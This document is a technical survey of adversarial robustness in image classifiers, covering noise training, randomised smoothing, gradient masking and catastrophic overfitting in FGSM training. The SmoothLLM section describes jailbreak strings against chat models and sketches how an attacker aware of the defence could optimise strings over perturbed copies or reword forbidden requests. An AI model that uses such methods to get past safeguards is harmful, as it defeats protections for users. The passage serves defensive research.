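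A low error rate in noise does not guarantee safety either, because a thin spike of errors could reach almost to the clean image while adding almost nothing to that rate. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the median distance from noisy images to the nearest error, so a low error rate is necessary for that distance to be large, but not sufficient.

Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and 200 steps of PGD on each copy. The results were already close to the theoretical limit. They infer that the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network gained its resistance to small perturbations mainly by making fewer errors in Gaussian noise. These measurements are good evidence about noisy starting points. For clean images, the evidence comes from comparing particular networks with the flat-boundary formula, and the result could fail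 for other networks.

### A robust MNIST network that handles noise badly

It does fail for the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which is robust to perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. Ford and colleagues tested it on several kinds of noise:

| Test images | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
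| Pepper noise on a fifth of pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise along the 100 main directions of variation | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random small displacements of pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The probable cause is that MNIST's pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can apply a threshold to each pixel and erase any shift too small to cross it. This stops an attacker limited to 0.3 per pixel, but Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.3 has no such limit and raises about a sixth of the pixels by more than 0.3. Thresholding also makes the network's response sharply nonlinear, so the flat-boundary formula no longer applies.

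Ford and colleagues propose using Gaussian noise to test adversarial defences. They examined several published ImageNet defences that only appeared to work because of gradient masking. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the test would have raised suspicion. But it would also raise suspicion about the MNIST network, which is robust within its limit.

A network can also resist random noise but have almost no resistance to attack. Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a method that concentrates on the random perturbations with the highest losses. The network withstood at least 99% of random perturbations on 88.55% of test images, compared with 79.17% for an ordinary network. The noise-resistant network's accuracy under PGD was 0.71%.

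### What noise training improves, and later tests

Training on Gaussian noise can make a network more accurate on images with other kinds of corruption, but it lowers accuracy on some. Ford and colleagues used a benchmark that applies blur, fog, compression and other common corruptions at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network averaged 76.3% accuracy, one trained with a σ of up to 0.1 averaged 81.2%, and one trained with PGD averaged 80.9%. Raising the upper limit of σ to 0.4 lowered the average to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network. Under the most severe change of contrast, the ordinary network had 85.7% accuracy, the PGD-trained one 55.3%, and the one trained with a σ of up to 0.1 only 19.4%.

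What a network learns from noise can also be very narrow. An Inception v3 network trained on Gaussian noise classified 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly at the benchmark's highest level of Gaussian noise. Its accuracy fell to 10% on the benchmark's published files, which are the same kind of noisy photographs after JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference, and the compression errors weren't chosen to fool the network.

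More recent comparisons suggest that robustness to strong attacks brings robustness to random noise more than the reverse. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues found that training on random perturbations left accuracy near zero under strong attacks on every dataset. PGD training, however, led in Gaussian noise as it had in uniform noise, even over networks trained on Gaussian noise. At a noise level of 0.12, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network stayed correct 91.5% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the network trained on Gaussian noise.

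These percentages cover only the images that each network classified correctly before the noise was added. This favours PGD training, because the extra errors it causes on unaltered images are not counted. At a noise level of 0.08, PGD training scores 96.7% and Gaussian training 92.2%. Multiplying each score by the network's accuracy on unaltered images puts Gaussian training ahead, with roughly 86% of the whole test set against 81%. Ford and colleagues also found Gaussian training ahead on shot noise, which imitates a camera sensor in poor light, with 91.8% accuracy against 82.8% for PGD training.

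In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on adversarial examples even though their goal is to raise the probability that a classifier stays correct under random perturbations. They give less weight to the most damaging examples and report consistent improvements.

Image size limits the gain further. *PDA* (2019), which proposes a different way of adding perturbations during training, reports that Gaussian noise did little for adversarial robustness on ImageNet as images became larger. This may be because the reach of an l-infinity attack grows with the square root of the number of pixels. On a 224 × 224 colour image, even an attack with an ε of 1/255 can move the image about 1.2 towards a boundary that faces in a random direction, seven times as far as the same ε would on CIFAR-10.

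According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018), robustness to Gaussian noise is much easier to achieve than robustness to crafted perturbations, and others had shown that training on Gaussian noise alone was an ineffective defence. The paper's method adds noise both during training and when the classifier is in use, which makes it possible to prove a minimum distance from an input to the nearest error.

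## Noise training with voting: how randomised smoothing gives a guarantee

Randomised smoothing adds a provable guarantee to noise training. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) trained networks on images with added Gaussian noise, then classified each new image by a majority vote over a network's predictions on noisy copies of it. They proved that no perturbation below a certain l2 length can change the outcome of the vote, and showed how to compute that length for each image. Earlier proofs for the same procedure guaranteed protection only against smaller perturbations.

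The method builds a new classifier g from an ordinary network f. For an image x,

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c )

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling.

### Prediction and certification

To predict a class, they run the network on n noisy copies of the image and count the answers. They then test whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between the two most common answers, and abstain if it could. At their threshold of 0.1%, a 70–30 split among 100 copies is decisive, but they abstain on a 60–40 split. On ImageNet with a σ of 0.25, predicting from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image and gave the right answer on 65% of images, with 12% abstentions. With 10,000 copies, accuracy rose to 69%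 and abstentions fell to 1%.

Certifying an image takes many more copies:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true vote share, meaning the share it would get from infinitely many copies. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
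4. If p is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal CDF. Step 2 needs fresh copies because if a class came first partly by luck, its share of the copies used to select it would be inflated. The bound in step 3 is roughly the lowest true share that would give a count this high once in 1,000 attempts.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the true vote share is 99%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Estimating the vote share from a sample lowers the radius. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the lower bound on the share is 98.9% and the certified radius is 0.57. With 99 votes from only 100 copies, the bound drops to 91.1% and the radius to 0.34.

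Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.81σ, or 0.95 in the example. Certifying 4σ would take about 220,000 unanimous copies.

### Why the guarantee holds

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, the whole cloud shifts by δ. The shifted cloud overlaps the original, so a network that gives the right answer almost everywhere in the original cloud can't be wrong everywhere in the shifted one.

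Cohen and colleagues work out the worst case. Among all networks that classify a share p of the first cloud correctly, they look for the one that does worst on the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, this network makes its errors wherever the second cloud is densest relative to the first. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, that ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and stays constant at right angles to it. The worst network therefore has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, and its share of correct answers on the second cloud is

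Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so any perturbation shorter than that leaves the vote correct. In the example with a 99% share, the correct class keeps at least 91% of the votes under a perturbation of length 0.25, and at least 63% under one of length 0.5.

The theorem for any number of classes also uses an upper bound q on the runner-up's share:

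R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

The certification procedure sets q to 1 − p, which gives the simpler formula. Cohen and colleagues found that this reduces the certified radius only slightly, because the runner-up usually gets most of the remaining votes.

The radius is given by the same formula that linked noise error to distance for a flat boundary. The earlier result assumed flatness, but this one holds for a boundary of any shape, because a flat boundary is the worst case over all networks. Vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, since for any longer perturbation some network with the same shares would fail.

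### Why the network still needs noise training

The certificate covers only the vote, not the network used alone. An attacker can still fool that network by moving an image into a thin region that it misclassifies. But when the smoothed classifier makes noisy copies of the image, nearly all of them land outside that region and outvote the rest. A two-class linear classifier has no such regions, and Cohen and colleagues show that voting leaves all its answers unchanged.

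The theorem holds for any network, including one trained only on clean images, but the certificate is useful only if the correct class wins most of the votes. At a σ of 0.25, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 14 away from the original in l2 distance, and ordinary training includes no such images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares three smoothing methods with and without noise training. These methods use other kinds of noise and certify an l1 radius, a limit on the sum of all pixel shifts. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, they certified 10% to 13% of images without noise training, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve, and 56% to 70% with it.

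Noise training suits voting because a vote share is an average over random noise. Cohen and colleagues show that minimising the usual loss on noisy images approximately maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of classifying noisy copies correctly. Noise training doesn't remove rare damaging perturbations, but these hardly affect the vote. The noise levels in training and voting should match, because certified accuracy fell when they differed. Training on too little noise seemed to do more harm than training on too much.

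Another option is to clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which studies this approach, attributes the poor performance of smoothed classifiers to base networks that are not robust to Gaussian noise.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from a chance of at most 0.1% that any given certificate is wrong. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

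| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The zeros occur because the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

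On ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius, randomised smoothing certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness levels each. The test used only 500 images, so the larger percentages have a margin of error of about four points either way. No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time.

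### Training against the vote

Noise training can be improved even for this purpose. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained on adversarial examples computed against the smoothed classifier. Their attack averages the network's probability for the correct class over m noisy copies and follows the gradient that lowers this average:

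maximise over x′ within ε of x:  −log( E over η of [ F(x′ + η)_y ] )

Here F(·)_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that instead averages the losses of the individual copies, but it was not effective. The loss on a copy can grow without limit as the network becomes more confidently wrong, but each copy still counts as only one vote. Averaging the probabilities before taking the loss comes closer to counting votes.

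For each training image, Salman and colleagues computed an adversarial example, added noise to it and updated the network on the noisy versions. They kept the network design and certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracies were:

| Training | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 61% | 43% | 22% | 7% |
| Adversarial examples for the vote, with noise | 73% | 58% | 38% | 18% |
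| The same, with pre-training and unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 37% | 18% |

For each radius, they chose the best of hundreds of settings for their method, but the best of only four noise levels for plain noise training. This favours their method slightly, but gaps of up to 16 points on 10,000 test images are too large to come from that choice. Extra data helped mostly at small radii.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Salman and colleagues computed these training examples with only one noise draw per image and one or two attack steps. So even a fairly weak attack can improve on noise training alone when it targets the classifier the defender will use. Ordinary PGD training of the base network, with or without added noise, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than training against the vote.

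### Small radii, one norm and many copies

The guarantee is for l2 perturbations, while most experiments so far have used an l-infinity limit. An l2 certificate of radius R also covers every l-infinity perturbation of size up to R/√d, where d is the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.435 is enough for an l-infinity limit of 2/255, and the best network of Salman and colleagues was certifiably correct on 68.2% of images at that limit. The usual limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and their best certified accuracy at 1.75 was 25%.

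On ImageNet, a limit of 1/255 requires a radius of about 1.5. At that radius, Salman and colleagues certified 38.2% of images, compared with 28.6% for noise training alone. A limit of 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 copies would take a σ of at least 3.2, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

If an image has twice the width and height, a classifier can average each block of four pixels and tolerate twice as much noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that this doubles the certified radius. The l2 length of an l-infinity attack also doubles, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

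Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, cut the average time by a factor of up to 55 by fixing the radius in advance and drawing more noisy copies only for difficult images. They also combined 3 to 10 networks into one base classifier, whose answers varied less with the noise. Combining them raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21%.

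*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certification almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing. On CIFAR-10, its method has a certified accuracy of 84.3% at an l1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method the paper lists. These figures are not comparable with the l2 results, because an l1 limit allows only some of the perturbations within an l2 limit of the same size. The method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so its certificates may be only as reliable as that approximation.

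*LipNeXt* (2026) favours networks with a deterministic guarantee, which needs no sampling. It argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain without changing the winner of the vote, because a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, partly because the guarantees cover only additive perturbations. A small rotation, for example, can be a very large change in l2 distance.

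### Test-time noise without a certificate

Some defences add noise at test time but make a single prediction, without a vote or a proof. Their developers can measure robustness only by attacking them, and the noise makes a standard gradient attack unreliable. The attacker has to choose one perturbation before the defender draws the noise, and a gradient computed with one draw may point in a direction that doesn't fool the model on the next.

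An adaptive attacker therefore averages the gradient over many draws at every step, which is called expectation over transformation. The mean squared error of this average is V/K, where K is the number of draws and V is the variance of the single-draw gradients. Salman and colleagues measured how the number of draws affects attacks on the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. With one draw per step, their attack was weaker than plain PGD on the base network, but it grew stronger up to about 128 draws.

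Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, added noise to a network's weights and learned the amount for each layer during PGD training. Under a seven-step PGD attack, the network had 45.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.1% for a network trained on PGD examples without weight noise. Switching the noise off at test time left accuracy on unaltered images at about 85% but reduced accuracy under attack to 31.5%, so the advantage depended on randomness during the attack.

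Rakin and colleagues argued that the noise did more than spoil the attacker's gradients, because accuracy levelled off after 40 PGD steps when they increased the number to 100. But each step still followed the sign of a gradient from a single noise draw, and taking more steps only partly substitutes for averaging over many draws. Their result doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain against an attack that averages gradients.

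Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, did average the gradients. They froze an adversarially trained network, inserted small trainable modules and trained these on adversarial examples under Gaussian noise. To classify an image, the network adds noise once, smooths the image with a filter and makes one prediction. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.0% for the original network to 76.1%, close to the 82.3% on unaltered images. Without the filter, accuracy was 70.0%. Without the filter or the noise, it was 37.4%, lower than the original network's.

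The attacks in these tests averaged gradients over 20 draws per step, which may be far too few. Ye and colleagues found that, without the filter, gradients from different draws were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.001. If the gradients are all about equally long, V is then roughly 1,000 times the squared length of the true average gradient, and the squared error after 20 draws is still about 50 times that squared length. For a network with noise but no added modules, the average cosine was 0.43, and 20 draws would reduce the squared error to about 7% of the true average gradient's squared length. PGD can make progress with poor estimates because some errors cancel over many steps, but a stronger attack would use many more draws.

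The results without the filter also support this. Accuracy under PGD fell from 74.9% with 5 draws per step to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, and was still falling at 30. With the filter, it fell only from 80.5% to 79.7% between 5 and 30 draws. Ye and colleagues interpret this as stability, though it could also mean that 30 draws are too few to reveal much. Accuracy was about 76% under two other attacks, one that computed gradients with the noise switched off and one that used no gradients but averaged 20 predictions for each query. These tests don't rule out a better attack, and no certificate sets a lower limit on the accuracy that would remain under one.

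### SmoothLLM: voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies voting to chat models. The defence makes several copies of a user's prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and bases its reply on the majority outcome. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as a wrapper that fits around any language model. The defence involves no noise training, so it relies on the model's existing ability to understand text with typos.

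It works against GCG because the strings that GCG finds stop working after small random changes. Inserting random characters amounting to 10% of the string's length, or replacing a continuous stretch of that size, cut the attack success rate to below 1%. An ordinary request usually remains readable after such changes.

However, GCG had optimised these strings without the random changes, so the result does not measure resistance to an adaptive attack. An attacker who knows about the defence could choose strings by their average success over many altered copies, as Salman and colleagues did with noisy images. The attacker could also reword the forbidden request in ordinary prose, which depends much less on exact characters. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not apply here, because it covers Gaussian noise on numerical inputs, not edits of text.

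## One-step gradient attacks in training: models that learn to break the attack

Unlike random noise, a one-step attack such as FGSM follows the network's own gradient, but training changes that gradient. The training loss can fall either because the network becomes robust or because the gradient stops pointing towards perturbations that would fool the network. Several groups have trained networks that resist the training attack but almost no other attacks.

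### One step against twenty on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained their main Inception v3 network on one-step perturbations towards the class that it considered least likely:

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, least likely class))

They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with attacked versions. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, because networks trained with a fixed ε had become robust only to attacks of that size.

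They then tested the network with the same one-step attack and with two iterative attacks, which take steps of one brightness level. With a limit of 16, the iterative attacks take 20 steps. The accuracies were:

| Attack | Undefended, limit 2 | Trained, limit 2 | Undefended, limit 16 | Trained, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 73.5% | 29.5% | 73.9% |
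| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 29.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 31.4% | 30.0% | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The trained network scored 77.6% on unaltered images and nearly as high under the one-step attack. Repeating the same attack in small steps removed almost all of that protection. When the small steps led away from the correct class instead, the trained network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one at every limit.

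Doubling the number of filters in every layer almost closed the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under one-step attacks, but the gap under iterative attacks stayed large for every network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples but saw no benefit, perhaps because their networks were too small.

They still saw some protection against black-box attackers who compute perturbations on another network, because iterative perturbations transferred poorly. When examples that fooled one Inception v3 network were given to a second copy with different starting weights, the second copy misclassified 56% of those made with FGSM but only 13% of those made with many steps towards the least likely class. A black-box attacker would therefore have to rely on one-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist.

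### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used ordinary FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. It was correct on 76.6% of unaltered images, 88.7% of images attacked with a limit of 8, and 87.0% of those attacked with a limit of 16.

They attributed this to FGSM's use of the correct label. Suppose the gradient tends to produce one pattern of brighter and darker pixels for photographs of cats and another for photographs of dogs. A network that learns to recognise the patterns FGSM adds can then classify the photographs from those patterns alone. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking, and they define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

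The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the correct label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues also found leaking in the FGSM-trained MNIST network from the 2014 paper. With an ε of 0.3, the network leaked 79 of 10,000 labels, too few to notice among the many errors the attack caused.

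They therefore advise against measuring robustness with the usual FGSM, and suggest replacing the true label with the network's prediction. But leaking can't explain the 73.9% in the table, because the attack towards the least likely class never uses the correct label. Training must have weakened the one-step attack on that network in some other way.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how. One-step training replaces the worst perturbation in the min-max objective with the result of a single step, δ₁, which depends on the weights:

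minimise over θ:  E over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x + δ₁(θ), y) ]

A sufficiently flexible network can bring this loss close to zero in two very different ways:

robust network:  L(θ, x + δ₁, y) ≈ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

broken attack:  L(θ, x + δ₁, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

No permitted perturbation does much damage to the robust network, while the network that learned to break the attack is still vulnerable to perturbations that a single gradient step misses. Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution degenerate and compare it to reward hacking, in which an AI system satisfies its formal objective through behaviour that its designer did not intend.

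Suppose that along the direction of the gradient sign, the loss is 0.2 at the original image, rises to 4 halfway to the perturbation limit, and falls to 0.1 at the limit. FGSM moves the full distance in one step and lands where the loss is 0.1, so training on that example has almost nothing to correct. PGD moves in small steps, so it stops near the peak.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such curvature in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They compared the one-step and multi-step perturbations for the same image, which would point the same way if the loss were linear. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.13 for an undefended network and 0.02 after one-step training. The one-step attack reached 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on the undefended network and 7% after one-step training. The trained network's average gradient was larger than the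 undefended network's, at 0.17 against 0.10, so the loss had not simply become flat around the images.

Next, they attacked both networks with a limit of 16/256 on 10,000 test images. The error rates were:

| Attack | Undefended | After one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One step, computed on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
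| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

An attacker who knows the weights can do everything that an outsider can, so white-box attacks should be at least as strong as black-box attacks. The white-box step was much stronger than the transferred one on the undefended network, but almost ten points weaker on the trained network. The trained network's own gradient had therefore become less useful for attacking it than a different network's gradient. This result also weakened the hope that one-step training would stop black-box attackers.

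Perturbations computed on the trained network were weak even against networks that had not been trained on attacks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the undefended Inception v3. Training had therefore made the perturbations themselves less harmful, because if the network had only learned to recognise one-step perturbations, the ones computed on it should have worked as well as any others on Inception v4.

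The random step in the table is an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed to get past the curvature close to the image. It first moves every pixel up or down at random by half the limit, then computes the gradient at the new point and uses the other half of the limit to follow it:

x′ = x + (ε/2) · sign(noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε/2) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

For the attack towards the least likely class, the second step has the opposite sign and uses that class as y. The random version computes only one gradient, yet it raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also beat the attack with two gradient steps, so a random first step was more useful than one along the gradient. On Inception ResNet v2, another network trained on one-step attacks, two gradient steps did slightly better than the random version, with 41.6% errors against 37.5%.

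In a 2018 paper, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that are no longer useful to an attacker. Their general lesson was that masking the gradient stops only attacks that depend on it. An adaptive attacker can estimate a useful gradient another way or take one from another model. The paper lists warning signs that researchers can check for, including black-box attacks that beat white-box attacks and one-step attacks that beat iterative ones. The network in the table clearly shows the first of these signs.

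### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate solution is possible because the network being trained also produces the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the network's control over the attacks with ensemble adversarial training, in which each batch uses one-step perturbations computed on either the current network or one of several finished networks with fixed weights. The current network can't weaken the perturbations computed on the finished networks, so it can lower its loss on those examples only by classifying them correctly.

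To test the result, they took perturbations from networks that had played no part in training. The last column gives the highest error rate among 20 such attacks:

| Inception v3 training | Unaltered images | White-box one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
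| Ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Ensemble training lowered the error under transferred attacks by about seven points. Adding a third fixed network hardly lowered it further, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from separating the attacks from the trained network, not from their variety. The gradients also became more useful for attacks again. The one-step attack reached 13% to 18% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, up from 7%, and two gradient steps were again more effective than the random step.

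The method failed against attackers who know the model's weights. Error rates under white-box iterative and random-step attacks were about the same as after ordinary one-step training. Tramèr and colleagues proposed it only as a defence against black-box attackers, and even for those, their theorem covers only future attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training.

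An ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on black-box attacks. It averaged 95.3% accuracy under attack on a set of easy images, compared with 97.9% without attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then released its weights, which let entrants target it directly. In the final round, the winning defence scored as well on average but only 11.8% against some attacks. The team with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, randomly altered images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network.

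### FGSM with a random start

By 2018, most researchers considered one-step training ineffective against strong attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, showed that a small change could make it work. They began each attack at a random point within the limit, took one gradient step from there, and clipped the result back to the limit. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, they tested against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

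| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

With the 10/255 step, training took 12 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 69 minutes for PGD training with the same speed-ups. Wong and colleagues describe the method as just as effective as PGD training. That is consistent with older published PGD results of around 46%, but PGD training scored 4.6 points higher in their own like-for-like comparison.

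The 46.06% could also have come from masked gradients, since PGD depends on gradients too. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues ruled this out for a small network by exact verification, which proves for each image whether any permitted perturbation changes the answer. At an ε of 0.1, they verified 96.8% of images as robust for the network trained with one step and 96.7% for one trained with PGD. Exact verification is too slow for larger networks or for an ε of 0.3.

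Tramèr and colleagues had also tried training on their random-step attack, but their MNIST network reached only 18.0% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps. Wong and colleagues got better results mainly because they changed the starting point. Tramèr's random step moves every pixel by exactly half the limit, while Wong's draws each pixel's shift uniformly from the whole permitted range. When Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks with each version, Tramèr's averaged 34.6% under PGD and varied enormously between runs. Changing only the starting point raised the average to 72.9%, and also taking a full-length gradient step raised it to 86.2%.

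### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues noticed that in failed runs, the network first became moderately robust, then lost all its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the data, while its accuracy under FGSM rose sharply. They named this catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones, but here the network overfits to the FGSM attack, and its PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images. Stopping plain FGSM training before the collapse preserved 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but ending training early left accuracy on unaltered images at only 71.14%.

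Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a collapse on CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 8/255 and no random start, in which the network first moved towards the robust solution and then switched to the degenerate one. Around epoch 23 of 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so the one-step attack had been nearly as good as the multi-step one.

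To measure what had changed, they compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

Here η is uniform noise within the limit. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear around the image, because the gradient is then the same everywhere, and 0 if the gradients at neighbouring points are at right angles. During the epoch of the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. A single gradient then gave almost no information about the loss elsewhere within the limit, so an attack that uses only one gradient could no longer work.

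The starting weights help explain why the collapse comes late. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that their network's alignment was already 0.85 before training, and they proved that it can't be below 0.5 for a simple one-layer network with many random filters. FGSM is therefore a good attack at first, and the network has to learn the weights that defeat it.

They found such weights in a one-layer, four-filter network that had also collapsed. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Even slight noise switched many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters.

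A collapsed network may resist only steps of certain sizes. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so the smaller step did more damage. They call this epsilon overfitting. It matches the invented example of a loss that peaks partway to the limit and fits the earlier finding by Kurakin and colleagues that training with a fixed ε gives robustness only to that ε.

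### Does the random start work through variety or through length?

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM moves each pixel by the full limit, or not at all if the gradient is zero, so the network may never learn to handle intermediate shifts. In support of this, they found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network contained more intermediate shifts than those against a robust one.

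Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by pushing every pixel of each PGD perturbation to the full limit, up or down, before training on it, which removed the variety in the size of the shifts. Over five runs, accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Networks can therefore become robust without training on intermediate shifts, if the attack picks the directions well.

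They proposed that the random start works by shortening the perturbation. When the noise and the gradient step push a pixel the same way, clipping cuts off the excess, and when they push in opposite ways, they partly cancel. For a gradient step of length α and an image with d values, the root-mean-square length of the result is

√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

At the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, α = 1.25ε, the formula gives a perturbation length of about 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM. The error from treating a curved loss as linear grows roughly with the square of the length, so a perturbation 11% shorter reduces the error by about a fifth. At α = 2ε, the length is exactly ε√d, because every pixel ends up at the limit whatever the noise was. This is the 16/255 step in the table, where training collapsed despite the random start.

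If only the length of the perturbation matters, FGSM with a slightly smaller step and no randomness should do as well as FGSM with a random start. For a limit of 8/255, the matching step is about 7/255. With early stopping in every case, models trained with this smaller step reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM. The 0.25-point difference from the random start is within the variation between runs, so the test showed no benefit from randomness itself.

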